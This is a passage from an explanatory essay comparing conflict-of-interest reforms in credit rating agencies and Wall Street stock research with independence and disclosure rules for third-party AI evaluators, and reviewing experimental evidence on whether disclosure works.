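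Agencies can give lower ratings overall and still favour particular clients. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's credit rating falls. One such loan to Disney, for up to $2.25 billion, cost the same whether S&P rated the company A+ or A, but a downgrade to A- would have cost Disney up to $225,000 more a year. An agency that judged only credit risk would ignore which downgrades raise the borrower's interest rate.

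The agencies were less likely to downgrade a company when the downgrade would cost it more. For each one-standard-deviation increase in that cost, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about 25%. In 1,000 company-quarters, that is roughly 19 downgrades instead of 26. The agencies were also slower to make the downgrades they did make, and the effect was larger for their most profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana found the same pattern within a single loan over time, so it can't be explained simply by more promising companies choosing loans that penalize downgrades.

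The banks that made the loans charged higher interest where the agencies had more reason to be lenient, so they seem to have understood the conflict of interest. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and the investors who bought them demanded much less compensation for the conflict. Inflated ratings therefore probably did the most harm to the people who knew least about how the agencies worked.

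This favouritism was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, which includes the 2006 Act, the main conflict rules and Dodd-Frank. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, to settle with the US government and several states over ratings from before the crisis. Both promised to protect the quality of their ratings, but Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the favouritism weakened after the settlements.

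The evidence on government bonds is somewhat more hopeful. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers four agencies' ratings of countries from 2000 to 2016 and finds that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. But countries are a special case because they usually pay little or nothing for their ratings and can't easily avoid being rated.

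### Which rules have evidence behind them

There is strong evidence that three conflicts of interest distort credit ratings: an agency's sales of other services, its owners' investments and its analysts' interest in working for a particular employer. In each case, researchers compared two agencies' ratings of the same company or bond, or one analyst's work on different employers, so general differences between borrowers can't explain the results. This is a sound basis for limiting all three conflicts, but evidence that a conflict distorts ratings doesn't by itself show that a rule against it works.

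There is far less evidence about the rules themselves. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the 10 percent revenue limit, the look-back reviews, the European ownership limits or the data-sharing websites. Almost no deals have fallen under Europe's rotation rule, and the United States never tried assignment. The studies that come closest to testing reform as a whole found that ratings became more cautious after Dodd-Frank, but that agencies did no less to favour clients for whom a downgrade would be expensive. These studies can't rule out that the agencies would have behaved worse without the rules.

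Each rule took effect for everyone on the same day. Regulators could have learned much more by introducing the rules gradually. For example, if the SEC had applied the ban on joint sales and analysis to a random half of the agencies' industry teams a year early, researchers could have compared the two halves.

The structure of the industry has barely changed. S&P, Moody's and Fitch still issue more than nine-tenths of outstanding ratings, according to the SEC staff's annual reports, and most registered agencies, including these three, get their revenue mainly from issuers' fees. The same three companies are far ahead in Europe, according to ESMA's annual comparisons. Even Egan-Jones, which began as an alternative paid by investors, now charges issuers to rate private debt. In 2022 it and its founder, Sean Egan, paid about $2 million in penalties to settle SEC charges that he had taken part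 in both sales and rating decisions and that the agency had rated a client that supplied more than a tenth of its revenue.

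## What did reform change in Wall Street stock research?

Stock research is a better test of reform than credit ratings. In 2003 US regulators punished a group of investment banks and imposed stricter rules on them than on their competitors, so researchers could compare the two groups' advice.

### Advice from the company's own bank

"Sell-side" analysts, who work for banks and brokers, forecast companies' earnings and rate their shares as a buy, hold or sell. Investors seldom paid for this advice directly. Banks funded it with income from trading commissions and investment banking, which includes underwriting (selling a company's new shares to investors) and advising on mergers.

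A well-known analyst could help a bank win underwriting business. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) cites surveys in which about 75 percent of executives taking their companies public called the analyst's reputation and the research department key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who contributed to underwriting could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. A Morgan Stanley memo from the early 1990s set out a policy "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

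Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, and the 214 "buy" recommendations that analysts issued on them in the following year. A year after the recommendation, shares that the lead underwriter's analyst had recommended trailed those of similar-sized companies by 5.3 percentage points, while shares that other brokers had recommended were 13.1 points ahead.

Underwriters' recommendations did worse than other brokers', even though an underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares. Differences in skill between banks can't explain this, since 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did worse when recommending clients than when recommending other companies. But a company may hire the bank whose analyst honestly thinks most highly of it, much as a bond issuer shops for a rating. Michaely and Womack put such explanations to about 30 investment professionals,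 who thought conflicts of interest were more likely. The timing of the recommendations is better evidence of a conflict. Underwriters tended to recommend shares that had lagged the market over the previous month, while other brokers recommended shares that had done well, which suggests that some underwriters were trying to support a client's falling price.

Analysts also had career reasons to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed 12,336 analysts from 1983 to 2000 and recorded who moved between prestigious and less prestigious firms. Analysts in the least accurate tenth were 62 percent more likely than average to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90 percent more likely to move up and 38 percent less likely to move down. Moves up were rare, so the 90 percent increase means roughly 52 a year for every 1,000 analysts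 at the less prestigious firms, instead of 27.

For analysts who covered companies their own bank had underwritten, optimism gave even more protection against a move down, and accuracy mattered less. Accuracy also mattered less after 1995, as the boom in internet shares took hold. Hong and Kubik couldn't observe what analysts earned or why they were hired, so some optimists may have advanced because they were persuasive rather than compliant. Either way, an ambitious analyst had a reason to lean towards optimism even if no banker asked for a favour.

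### Who took the advice at face value

Some of the optimism appears to have been deliberate. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared each analyst's recommendations with the same analyst's earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely favoured a company should be optimistic in both. But among analysts whose bank was the company's underwriter, those with the most favourable recommendations made the most pessimistic earnings forecasts. A low forecast helps a company's managers because they can announce that they beat it. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that professionals with conflicts of interest are biased but always sincere.

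The two economists also studied how investors responded, in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), using the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to separate large investors from small ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted the advice even more when it came from the underwriter's analyst. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying after a "strong buy" or a "buy" and doing nothing after a "hold".

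The prospectus named the underwriter, so small investors had access to the most important fact about the conflict but did not act on it. Large investors could afford to learn what the ratings meant in practice. In AI, a rival developer's staff can probably interpret a carefully worded safety report, but members of the public who see one sentence of it in the news are in much the same position as the small investors.

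### The emails

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch in 2001 and published many of its internal emails in April 2002. Merrill's best-known internet analyst, Henry Blodget, had privately called the company InfoSpace a "piece of junk" while the bank gave it the highest rating. His group published no recommendations to sell from the spring of 1999 to the autumn of 2001. Merrill paid $100 million to settle with New York in May 2002 without admitting wrongdoing.

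The investigation then spread to other banks. At Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, the telecoms analyst Jack Grubman had raised his rating of AT&T in 1999, shortly before AT&T chose the bank to help sell shares in its wireless business. In an email, Grubman linked the higher rating to help from Citigroup's chief executive in getting Grubman's children into a sought-after nursery school. He later said he had made the story up. If the story was true, a disclosure form that asked only about shares and fees would not have revealed this influence on the rating.

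The emails showed that some analysts published opinions they did not hold. But the emails came from analysts whom investigators had reason to suspect, so they can't show how common the practice was. Michaely and Womack's results cover nearly all the large underwriters, though they can't show what any analyst believed. Together, the emails and these results made it hard for the banks to blame a few individuals.

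### The rules of 2002 and 2003

In May 2002 the SEC approved the first new rules, which applied to the whole industry and came from two self-regulatory bodies, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and the New York Stock Exchange. The rules required analysts to disclose conflicts of interest and barred investment bankers from influencing the content of research or deciding analysts' pay (FINRA, 2015). (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, took over from the two bodies in 2007.) Firms also had to publish the percentages of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells.

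In 2003 the SEC adopted Regulation Analyst Certification (Regulation AC), which requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their personal views and to state whether any of their pay was tied to the specific recommendation. The rule would have made Blodget sign a false statement each time he praised a company he thought was junk, but it would not have removed the pressure on him, and it does not address unconscious bias.

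The Global Research Analyst Settlement went much further but covered only 12 banks. Regulators announced it with ten banks in April 2003 and added Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners in 2004. The 12 paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014). Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

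The banks had to keep research physically and organisationally apart from investment banking. Analysts could no longer help pitch for business, and bankers lost their say over which companies analysts covered. Each bank also had to set up a committee to review every change of recommendation before publication (Piorkowski, 2024).

About $430 million of the money went to independent research. For five years, each bank had to pay for reports from at least three outside firms and give them to its customers for free. A consultant acceptable to the regulators, rather than the bank, chose those firms.

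Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, found that from 1996 to June 2003 independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed investment banks' by almost 8 percentage points a year. Most of that difference arose after the share boom ended in March 2000, when the banks were slow to downgrade companies in trouble. But the banks' hold and sell recommendations outperformed the independents' by about 4.5 points a year. The banks seem to have had good analysts whose advice was least reliable when it was favourable, so customers had reason to want research from both.

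### What analysts may own and must disclose now

FINRA replaced the 2002 rules with Rule 2241 in 2015. The rule covers the former settlement banks and more than 250 other firms, though it exempts firms that do very little investment banking from some of its provisions.

| | Global Settlement | FINRA Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between analysts and bankers | A chaperone from the legal or compliance staff had to be present | The firm must insulate analysts from bankers' pressure but can decide whether to use chaperones |
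| Analysts' pay | Could not depend on investment banking revenue, except as part of the firm's overall results | Can't reward work on particular deals or contributions to investment banking; reports must disclose any pay based partly on banking revenue |
| Independent research | Free to customers for five years | No requirement |
| Who can relax the terms | A federal court | FINRA, with the SEC's approval |

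Analysts may still own shares in the companies they cover, but FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* limits when they can trade. Analysts and members of their households may not trade against the analyst's latest published recommendation, except in cases of financial hardship that the firm has defined in advance. They may not use advance knowledge of a report to profit before its readers have had a reasonable chance to act on it. They also may not buy or receive shares in a company before its initial public offering if the analyst covers its industry. The old rules banned trading for 30 days before a report and five days after it, according to Knopman Marks' *FINRA’s New Equity Research Rule* (2015). A fixed ban is easier to enforce, but the new standard also covers an analyst who waits six days and still trades before a slow reader can react.

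Every report must disclose whether the analyst or a household member has a financial interest in the company, and what kind. It must also disclose whether the analyst's firm owns at least 1 percent of the company's shares, whether it received investment banking fees from the company in the past year, and whether it expects or intends to seek such fees in the next three months. The last item is unusually useful because it covers work the firm hopes to win. Few AI evaluators publish anything similar.

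The firm must also publish the percentage of its ratings in each category and the percentage of companies in each category that are banking clients. If 60 percent of the companies it rates "buy" are clients, but only 5 percent of those it rates "sell", a reader has reason to be suspicious even if no single report looks biased. A company may see a draft of a report about it only to check facts. A firm that stops covering a company must normally publish a final report and rating, so it can't quietly drop an embarrassing rating. Similar rules would fit AI evaluation well. An evaluator could publish how often it reached favourable conclusions about paying and non-paying developers, although with so few developers the percentages would mean little for several years.

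Firms don't always follow even the disclosure rules. FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for disclosure and supervision failures, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241*.

### Fewer buy ratings

Analysts' ratings became much less favourable around the time of the reforms. In a 2006 study of 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms, Barber, Lehavy and two colleagues found that buys fell from 74 percent of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42 percent in June 2003, while sells rose from 2 to 17 percent. But the fall in buys began two years before the first rules took effect, when share prices were collapsing and there was less underwriting business to win, so the reforms can't have caused all of it.

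The study also suggests that publishing the percentages gave investors useful information. Buy recommendations from the firms that issued the fewest outperformed those from the firms that issued the most by half a percentage point a month, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. Investors could use that pattern without knowing anything about a firm's clients.

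*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks did business with a company were no more likely than others to recommend buying its shares, though they were still reluctant to issue negative ratings. Buy recommendations became rarer and moved share prices more. Hold and sell recommendations became more common and less informative, and recommendations as a whole became less informative.

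Part of this change occurred because many banks replaced their five-step rating scales with three-step ones in 2002, which moved some mildly positive ratings into "hold". This made a bank look more cautious even if it hadn't changed its opinion of any company. A fair test therefore has to compare analysts' ratings of the same company at the same time.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned banks

In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes such a test, which she ran with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller on recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each recommendation was above or below the median recommendation among all analysts covering the same company. They then compared analysts whose bank had a relationship with the company, including as a debt underwriter or merger adviser, with analysts whose bank had none.

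Before the settlement, analysts at both the 12 sanctioned banks and the other banks favoured their banks' clients. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81 percent at the sanctioned banks and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at large banks outside the settlement, where analysts gave clients more positive ratings and fewer negative ones. The change in rating scales did not explain the results.

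Both groups had to follow the 2002 rules and Regulation AC, so if disclosure and certification had been enough, the bias should have fallen sharply at both. Larocque and the other two economists conclude that the industry-wide rules were "largely ineffective" at large unsanctioned banks. This is some of the best available evidence that disclosure doesn't cure a conflict of interest, but it doesn't cleanly compare disclosure with separation, because the 2002 rules also required some separation. The bias continued at the unsanctioned firms even though their bankers could no longer approve research or set analysts' pay.

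The sanctioned banks differed from other banks in at least three ways: they had stricter separation between research and banking, they had paid large fines, and newspapers had printed their emails. Larocque and the others stress the higher expected penalties for publishing biased research, which would mean that punishment caused much of the change. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) interpret the results in the same way. In the shading condition, fines and scrutiny raise d and R, while separating analysts' pay from banking reduces what the analyst personally stands to gain from V. The 12 banks went through these changes together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

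At the sanctioned banks, the remaining bias came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, and their replacements showed none. At the unsanctioned banks, both old and new analysts favoured clients. Fear of another fine should have affected both groups at the sanctioned banks, so the difference between them suggests that these banks changed whom they hired or how they trained them, and that some analysts from before the settlement kept their habits.

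The JOBS Act of 2012 provides a more direct test of separation, because it allowed analysts to participate more when smaller companies prepared to go public. Dambra and colleagues found that the underwriters' analysts then became more optimistic and less accurate. Investors who bought after these analysts' reports lost more than 3 percent by the company's next earnings announcement. The act also let these companies disclose less, which may have made their earnings harder to forecast, but that alone would not explain why the errors favoured the client.

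*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared US analysts whose banks were advising on mergers with their counterparts in other countries. Over a 180-day period around the merger announcement, the US analysts' optimism fell more, though the evidence for the 90 days before a merger was mixed.

The settlement did not end improper behaviour at the 12 banks. In 2014 FINRA fined ten firms, seven of them settlement banks, a total of $43.5 million because their analysts had helped them compete in 2010 for a role in a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us. That was a year after the period in which Larocque and the others found that the bias had disappeared. One case doesn't overturn a result based on thousands of recommendations, but it shows that the temptation remained when a large fee was at stake.

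### Conflicts the settlement left alone

The settlement dealt with investment banking fees but left analysts with other reasons to be biased. Mola and Guidolin (2007) found that analysts rated a company more favourably than outside analysts did, and that the gap grew with the amount their own bank's mutual funds had invested in the company. The result held after allowing for banking ties. Moody's similarly favoured companies in which its large shareholders had invested.

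Job prospects may even have become a stronger influence. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so might one day work for a company they assess. These analysts' forecasts for a potential employer started the year relatively optimistic and ended it relatively pessimistic, which gave the bank an easy target to beat. The pattern was stronger after the settlement. The most biased forecasters were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

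Reform also had drawbacks. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* reports that an unusually large number of top-ranked analysts left the profession once banking revenue no longer supported their pay. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has argued that research has shrunk since 2004, especially for smaller companies, according to Free Writings' *SEC Consents to Modifications to Global Research Settlement* (2025). Trading commissions fell steeply over the same years for unrelated reasons, so the settlement probably explains only part of the decline in research. Still, an independence rule that removes a source of income has to leave assessors another way to earn a living, and AI evaluators have fewer alternatives than banks do.

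### The end of the settlement

The settlement's special terms are no longer in force. The banks tried to end them in 2010, but the SEC accepted the removal of only some, as Posner recounts. They tried again in 2025, and on December 5 the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms, subject to court approval, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The federal court in New York had approved the change by early January 2026, when FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended it in *Time to Move On*.

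Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, had warned in the Wall Street Journal that the decision might corrupt analysts again, and he especially regretted the loss of the chaperones. Cook replied that the settlement was always meant to be temporary and that Rule 2241 covers far more firms. He added that the settlement had not stopped the banks bound by it from competing for the Toys "R" Us business, and that FINRA punished them under its general rules.

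The best study of industry-wide rules found that they did little at the large banks that had escaped punishment, though Cook is right that permanent rules for every firm are fairer than a court order against a few. The study's data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, which may work better. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since, but the end of the settlement makes a new one possible. If chaperones and court supervision were limiting the bias, the former settlement banks should favour their clients more in 2026 and 2027, while the other banks do not change.

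The remaining rules may also loosen, which would complicate that test. In *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie wants regulators to cut back the rules on who decides what analysts cover and on their pay, because he thinks they discourage useful research. FINRA met with firms in January 2026, and its October agenda listed a plan to "streamline" its research rules as far as the law allows, but it has not yet filed a proposal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires some separation of research from banking, so FINRA can't abolish that separation entirely.

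### Europe's attempt to make investors pay

The European Union tried to change who paid for research. Fund managers had received it from brokers in return for trading commissions, which came out of their customers' savings. Managers therefore had little reason to ask whether the research was worth the price, and brokers benefited from publishing whatever persuaded people to trade. From January 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules required managers to pay for research separately, either with their own money or from a budget agreed with customers.

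Most large managers chose to pay for research themselves and quickly found they needed less of it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2019 that research budgets at the firms it reviewed had fallen by 20 to 30 percent.

The research that survived was better on average. *Should Information Be Sold Separately?* (Guo and Mota, 2021) found that fewer analysts covered European companies after the change, mainly because large companies lost some of their many analysts. Less accurate analysts were more likely to stop, and the forecasts of those who remained improved. *The effects of MiFID II on sell-side analysts, buy-side analysts, and firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) also found less coverage, more accurate forecasts and stronger market reactions to recommendations. Both studies used companies outside Europe for comparison, so a worldwide change in research is an unlikely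 explanation.

Politicians nevertheless worried about small companies, which need analysts' attention to attract investors and had little coverage to lose. In 2022 the EU exempted research on companies worth less than €1 billion. From August 2024 Britain again let managers pay for research and trading together if they met conditions such as setting a budget and disclosing the cost. The EU then passed a similar change for companies of every size, which member states had to adopt by June 2026. Managers can still pay separately. In the United States, the law had always let managers use customers' commissions to buy research, as the SEC's *Investment Research, Revisited* explains.

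Paying for research separately improved the average report. It also reduced the number of reports, because each manager would rather let others pay for research that soon affects the share price anyway. Public safety reports on AI would have the same problem, but worse, because everyone who relies on a model benefits from an honest evaluation whether or not they helped pay for it.

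## Do disclosure and evaluators' own independence rules work?

AI evaluators wrote most of the independence rules they now follow, and those rules rely heavily on disclosure. Wall Street's rules also relied heavily on disclosure, but small investors still accepted conflicted advice without allowing for the conflict.

### What the rules require

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for individual evaluations, in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Conrad Stosz, who leads Transluce's governance work, was AEF-1's lead author, so the standard comes from people who have to meet it.

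Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers some common ones, such as shares in the developer and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* lists other conditions that concern the work itself: open-ended access to the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and freedom to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results.

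Nearly everyone accepts the ban on payment that depends on results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) both include it. The rule is easy to accept because it doesn't address the larger temptation to please the company to win the next contract.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed, also includes the ban. Its version covers any reward that depends on an embedded evaluator's findings, so it would also rule out a bounty for each jailbreak. Kalkar and colleagues also don't want evaluators to be paid more for favourable results or for finding more failures.

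Evaluators disagree about whether to accept ordinary fees. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee because it wants evaluation to become an established industry, but it refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This distinction is sensible because a contract fixes the service and the price, while a grant can be any size and depends on the donor's goodwill.

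METR's conflict policy uses a reasonable-person test, and METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain. Apollo takes staff members off an evaluation if it considers them to have a financial interest in the company. A paper by Brundage and colleagues goes further, proposing to bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company and to require other auditors to disclose theirs. It also calls for cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and companies in either direction, and for standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, but it doesn't commit their employers to its proposals.

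| Stake | AEF-1 | Rules, proposals and practices that go further |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Payment can't depend on the results | METR takes no money from AI companies; Transluce takes none for its OpenAI pilot |
| Equity | Disclosure | Apollo removes staff with a financial interest; Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from direct ownership |
| Family and friends | Disclosure of direct equity held by a spouse or dependant | METR has disclosed its staff's social ties to AI company employees |
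| Past and future jobs | Disclosure of simultaneous work for the developer or a direct competitor | Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions; OpenAI has a protocol on them for its embedded assessors |
| Donors | Donors' stakes in AI companies can stay undisclosed, according to Bak-Coleman | METR refuses gifts made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction |
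| In-kind support | Computing must be adequate for the tests | Transluce has published what OpenAI will supply for its pilot |

### A hard case

Suppose Ellen left an AI company last year and sold her shares, but her brother still owns $200,000 worth. She now works for an evaluator that is assessing the company's newest model. She is also discussing a job at the company that would pay $300,000 a year more than she earns now.

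If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1 percent, her brother would lose $2,000. If it also cut her chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points, she would lose $60,000 in expected pay in the first year alone. The job talks are by far the larger stake, but she would not have to report them on a form that covers only income and shares.

Ellen could truthfully state on AEF-1's checklist that she doesn't work for the company and that neither she nor a spouse owns its shares. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should still lead her to report her old job, her brother's shares and the job talks, but she or her employer would have to recognise without a prompt that these were potential conflicts. If they disclosed everything, they would meet the disclosure condition even if Ellen still wrote the report.

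Apollo's rule would take Ellen off the evaluation if Apollo counted a possible job as a financial interest, which it could reasonably do. METR relied on disclosure and a colleague's review in a similar case at Anthropic. Under a reasonable-person test, Ellen's position looks worse, because an informed outsider would consider her old job, shares and job talks together.

The equity ban that Brundage and colleagues propose wouldn't affect Ellen, since she has sold her shares and the others belong to her brother. The cooling-off periods they propose could affect her. A two-year wait after leaving the company would keep her off this assessment, and a one-year wait before joining a company she had assessed would make the job less tempting. The drawback is that evaluators badly need people who have recently worked inside a developer.

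Her employer could assign her to evaluate a rival company's model instead. That would remove most of the pressure from the job talks, but her brother would gain if bad news about the rival raised the value of his shares. She might also please her prospective employer by judging its competitor harshly.

### Bak-Coleman's gaps, checked against the text

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has gaps on jobs, competitors, personal relationships, future access and donors. He also complains that it runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy of the medical journal editors' committee takes about one. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access, computing and methods. His complaint about its references is stronger, because nearly all 39 concern AI, which suggests that its drafters made little use of decades of work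 on conflicts of interest in other fields.

The checklist has a gap on jobs, because its question covers only people who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Academic journals usually ask about recent ties too, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's examples include Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR. METR credits him in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his former job. Another is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

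Bak-Coleman found both men's past work on their own websites, so neither had hidden it, and nothing suggests that it affected the results. But readers shouldn't have to search each contributor's website. A disclosure question covering the past four years would have revealed the work in both cases.

Bak-Coleman's other example is the METR team member who discussed a job with Anthropic. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, so the checklist missed the conflict. METR reported the job talks elsewhere in its disclosures because of its own commitment to disclosure. An evaluator with less to lose from a scandal might have answered "No" without mentioning the talks.

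Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar that developer's rivals from doing so. If a rival owns part of the evaluator, AEF-1 requires only disclosure. American heart specialists use a stricter rule for treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

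The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further in its September letter, where it wrote that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. Adding this rule to the standard would close most of the gap. The rule still might not exclude Goodfire from assessing OpenAI, since there is no public evidence that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire gives Anthropic any control over it.

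AEF-1 covers direct equity held by an evaluator's spouse, equivalent partner or dependant, but not by a sibling. Any such rule needs a limit, because evaluators can't be expected to know what every relative owns. A workable rule would cover any large holding that the evaluator knows a family member has.

Evaluators can't solve the problem of future access by themselves, because the developer decides whom to invite back. The September letter instead asks the companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and to support funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A company could still decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason. Evaluators can at least tell readers when a renewal is pending, as Transluce did with its OpenAI pilot.

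Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors would be harder to address with a checklist, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. The evaluator could require anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 percent of its budget to disclose large AI holdings. Some donors would refuse, and a small nonprofit might have to give up either the money or the disclosure rule.

The Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly, but Bak-Coleman published the list only on December 3. After his first essay, people involved in the project had contacted him and cited AEF-1 as their answer on independence.

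### What evaluators may be unable to disclose

Contracts can be a more basic obstacle to disclosure. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One excerpt defines confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" and the tester's own work product. A tester bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose its fee or OpenAI's right to approve its report. OpenAI made the approval right public itself, and it has since let Apollo and Transluce publish many of the terms of their pilots. An independence standard would be safer if it required evaluators to secure the right to disclose such terms before starting work.

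Evaluators can disclose in-kind support, but disclosure doesn't give them control over it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and five colleagues studied who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access in 12 evaluation projects in Africa. They counted a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covered, but a company's credits as only partly so, because the company could withdraw them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control these resources never had more than partial independence.

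That result depends partly on how the researchers defined independence, and it doesn't show that any finding was biased. But the distinction is useful for assessing METR's free tokens. Readers learn less from knowing that a developer supplied the tokens than from knowing whether it could cut them off during an assessment.

### How advisers and their audiences respond to disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosure. Some participants estimated the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could examine the jars closely. One group of advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate. The rest earned more when the estimates were high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to the estimators in half of those cases.

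| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggested figures by $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their own estimates grew by $2.67, from $3.35 to $6.02. This extra discount was too small to offset the extra bias. Disclosure therefore left estimates further from those of people with unconflicted advisers, while the advisers earned more.

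Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has had fair warning. AI evaluators could feel both temptations, but unlike the students in the experiment, who advised strangers about coins, they have reputations to protect. They publish under their own names, often with their methods, and other experts can criticise them.

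In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict, yet could feel more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone reading a safety report alone wouldn't feel much of this pressure, but a company director or government official who hears the evaluator present it in person might. It would help if they learned about the conflict from someone else and decided after the evaluator had left.

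The effect of disclosure also depends on how carefully people read. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosure could increase trust in a blogger when people read quickly, because it made the blogger seem more expert. Readers who stopped to think trusted the blogger less. People who learn of an AI evaluation from a brief news item resemble the quick readers, so disclosure may increase their trust too.

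In other experiments, disclosure helped under some conditions. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down so that they could report having none. Dan Hendrycks gave up his equity in Gray Swan after public criticism, which fits this pattern, though his case also involved a political fight.

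The best argument for strict disclosure in AI is probably that it encourages evaluators to avoid conflicts of interest. Most would rather give up owning a developer's shares, taking its consulting work or discussing jobs with it during an assessment than publish that they had done so. Disclosing their need for access is unlikely to change what they do, because they can't avoid needing it.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers who worked under a strong norm of putting clients first, because it reminded them of that duty. AI evaluation is too new to have professional traditions like medicine's, and evaluators don't always agree on who their client is. A developer that pays for an evaluation might consider itself the client, while donors to a nonprofit evaluator expect the nonprofit to serve the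 public.

### Do expert readers do better?

Experts might use disclosures better than students looking at coins. John, Loewenstein and two colleagues tested how journal reviewers respond to disclosures in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), a randomised trial at the Annals of Emergency Medicine. Some reviewers received the authors' full conflict disclosures with each manuscript, and the others received only the usual information. The trial covered 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts.

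The disclosures made almost no difference to reviewers' scores. Reviewers who saw them gave manuscripts an average quality score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who didn't. For manuscripts whose authors had a conflict, scores were 0.11 points higher with disclosure (95 percent confidence interval: 0.05 lower to 0.26 higher). It is therefore very unlikely that disclosure led these reviewers to mark conflicted papers down by a meaningful amount.

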